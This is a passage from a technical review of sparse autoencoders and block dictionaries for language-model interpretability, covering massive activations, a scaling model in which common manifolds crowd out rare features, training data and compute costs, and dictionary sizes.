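Delisle and Tan's main remedy, which should work for any dictionary, is to remove the massive direction from the activations, train on the rest and add the direction back to the reconstruction. This raised the share of top latents that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and reduced the harm the reconstructions did to the language model's predictions by up to 44%. Leaving out the first token of each text is simpler but does not always work. It cuts the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B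 but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Massive activations also make explained variance misleading. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explain 99.96% of total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the massive direction unexplained. Comparisons between blocks and SAEs on such models should therefore use only the variance outside the massive direction.

### Common manifolds and rare features

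Michaud and colleagues turn their worry that common manifolds crowd out rare features into a model. Feature i is present on a fraction p_i of inputs, and the SAE gives it n_i of its N latents. The expected loss is

Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ_i n_i = N

where L_i(n) is the loss on feature i with n latents. The model assumes that features lie in orthogonal subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature.

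A one-dimensional feature that is either on or off needs a single latent, and more latents bring no further gain. If all features are like this, the SAE learns the N most common ones. For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that L falls as n^(−β). They also assume that p_i falls as i^(−(1+α)) when features are sorted by frequency. In the best allocation, one more latent is worth the same on every feature, which gives

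n_i ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, most latents go to the few most common manifolds, and the number of features captured grows only as N^(1/γ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, using ten times as many latents captures only five times as many features. In a simulation with one manifold and otherwise on-or-off features, an SAE with 100 million latents captured 3 million features.

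Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime. To estimate α, they measured how often latents fire in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. On a log-log plot, the firing rates fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their model is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which is on the harmless side of the threshold. Absorption and tiling also distort firing rates, as they point out, so neither estimate of α is reliable.

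They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which would be harmful for most positive values of α. But when the distance from the origin varied, the loss soon levelled off, as it had for the circle. The Gemma Scope decoders show little sign of heavy tiling, which would produce many latents with almost identical directions. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead.

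Subspace latents should remove the incentive to tile any feature that fits in a block, so in this model the manifold would behave like an on-or-off feature. In the simulated case, 100 million directions would make 33 million blocks of three, enough for about ten times as many features as the SAE found. In the harmless regime, the SAE would represent more features, because a one-dimensional feature would take up three directions in a block dictionary instead of one.

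Block splitting weakens this advantage but probably does not eliminate it. Split features in the Manifold Zoo nearly always used two blocks, and a constant factor of two would not change how the number of features grows with N. Features that span more dimensions than a block are a bigger concern, because additional blocks would keep lowering the loss. Michaud and colleagues are also unsure how manifolds that ripple through many dimensions affect SAEs. Repeating their single-manifold experiments with blocks would be an easy way to test this.

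### Data and compute

Every training example requires running the network under study. On Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found that producing the activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as training SASA on them. At that ratio, doubling the speed of dictionary training would save about 2% of the total time, while halving the number of tokens would save half. Dalili and Mahdavi ran all 32 layers of Mistral but needed only the first eight, and stopping there would reduce the ratio to about 6. Researchers can also save time by storing activations and reusing them for several dictionaries.

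Dalili and Mahdavi argue that splitting makes this expense worse, because training needs examples for every latent. Suppose N latents cover one feature and one is active at a time. For every latent to receive at least one example with probability 1 − δ, the number of examples must be at least

(N − 1) ln(N(1 − δ)/δ)

By contrast, if a feature spans r dimensions, has length t and lies in a d-dimensional activation space, then

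128 r² ln(2d/δ) (t/ε)²

examples are enough to estimate its subspace to within an error of ε. The table compares the two for a feature of six dimensions in GPT-2, with δ = 0.05 and the unknown constant in the covering bound set to 1.

| Tolerated error | Examples to reach every latent, at least | Examples sufficient for the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| t/10 | 1.4 million | 4.8 million |
| t/100 | 260 billion | 480 million |

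By these formulas, the subspace needs fewer examples than the tiling only when the error has to be small. But the second formula is extremely loose, because the theorem assumes noiseless examples that contain only this feature, and any six linearly independent examples of that kind determine the subspace exactly. The result supports the idea that a subspace needs less data than a tiling, though it does not predict how many tokens a real dictionary needs, since each activation also contains other features and noise.

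Orthonormal blocks require little extra computation. A QR decomposition of a block with three directions in 768 dimensions takes about 28,000 arithmetic operations, or 230 million for 8,192 blocks. Encoding one batch of 4,096 activations takes about 150 billion operations. Fel and colleagues also repeat the decomposition only every 20 steps. GPUs handle many small decompositions less efficiently than one large matrix product, but the difference in efficiency would have to be enormous to matter. The main drawback is the tied encoder, which cannot reduce interference between features as a separately learned encoder can.

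### How large the dictionaries are

Block dictionaries are still small compared with the largest SAEs.

| Dictionary | Network | Decoder directions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi | GPT-2 Small | up to 49,152 |
| Blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi | Mistral 7B | 32,768 |
| Blocks, Fel and colleagues | DINOv3 | up to 160,000 |
| Blocks, asher577 | Qwen3-8B | 262,144, of which about 23,000 are in live blocks |
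| Standard SAE, Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million |

Recent work has also widened the coverage of standard SAEs. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 65,000 latents at three places in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The smaller model has about 5.5 million latents at one setting. They list similar collections for other model families, including Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. By contrast, each block dictionary for language models in the table covers a single layer.

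One comparison suggests that blocks can work well with few active numbers. On Mistral 7B, SASA had a CE score of 95.1% with about 80 active numbers, while a published SAE had 94.1% with 285. SASA also used half as many directions and half as many training tokens. However, the published SAE is an older design with an L1 penalty, which may explain some of the gap. In a similar comparison on GPT-2, with 60 active numbers each, a published SAE scored 98.0% and SASA scored 97.1%.

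The GPT-2 results also give a reason to be cautious about larger dictionaries, because SASA's advantage in family absorption shrinks as the dictionary widens. The table shows the lowest mean absorption among the three SAEs minus SASA's, in percentage points.

| Decoder directions | 60 active numbers | 120 active numbers | 240 active numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 37.9 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| 24,576 | 26.5 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
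| 49,152 | 15.4 | 18.1 | 0.5 |

In the widest dictionary with the most active numbers, the difference is much smaller than the variation between training runs. Three widths are too few to extrapolate from, but the largest SAE has more than 300 times as many directions as the widest of these dictionaries.
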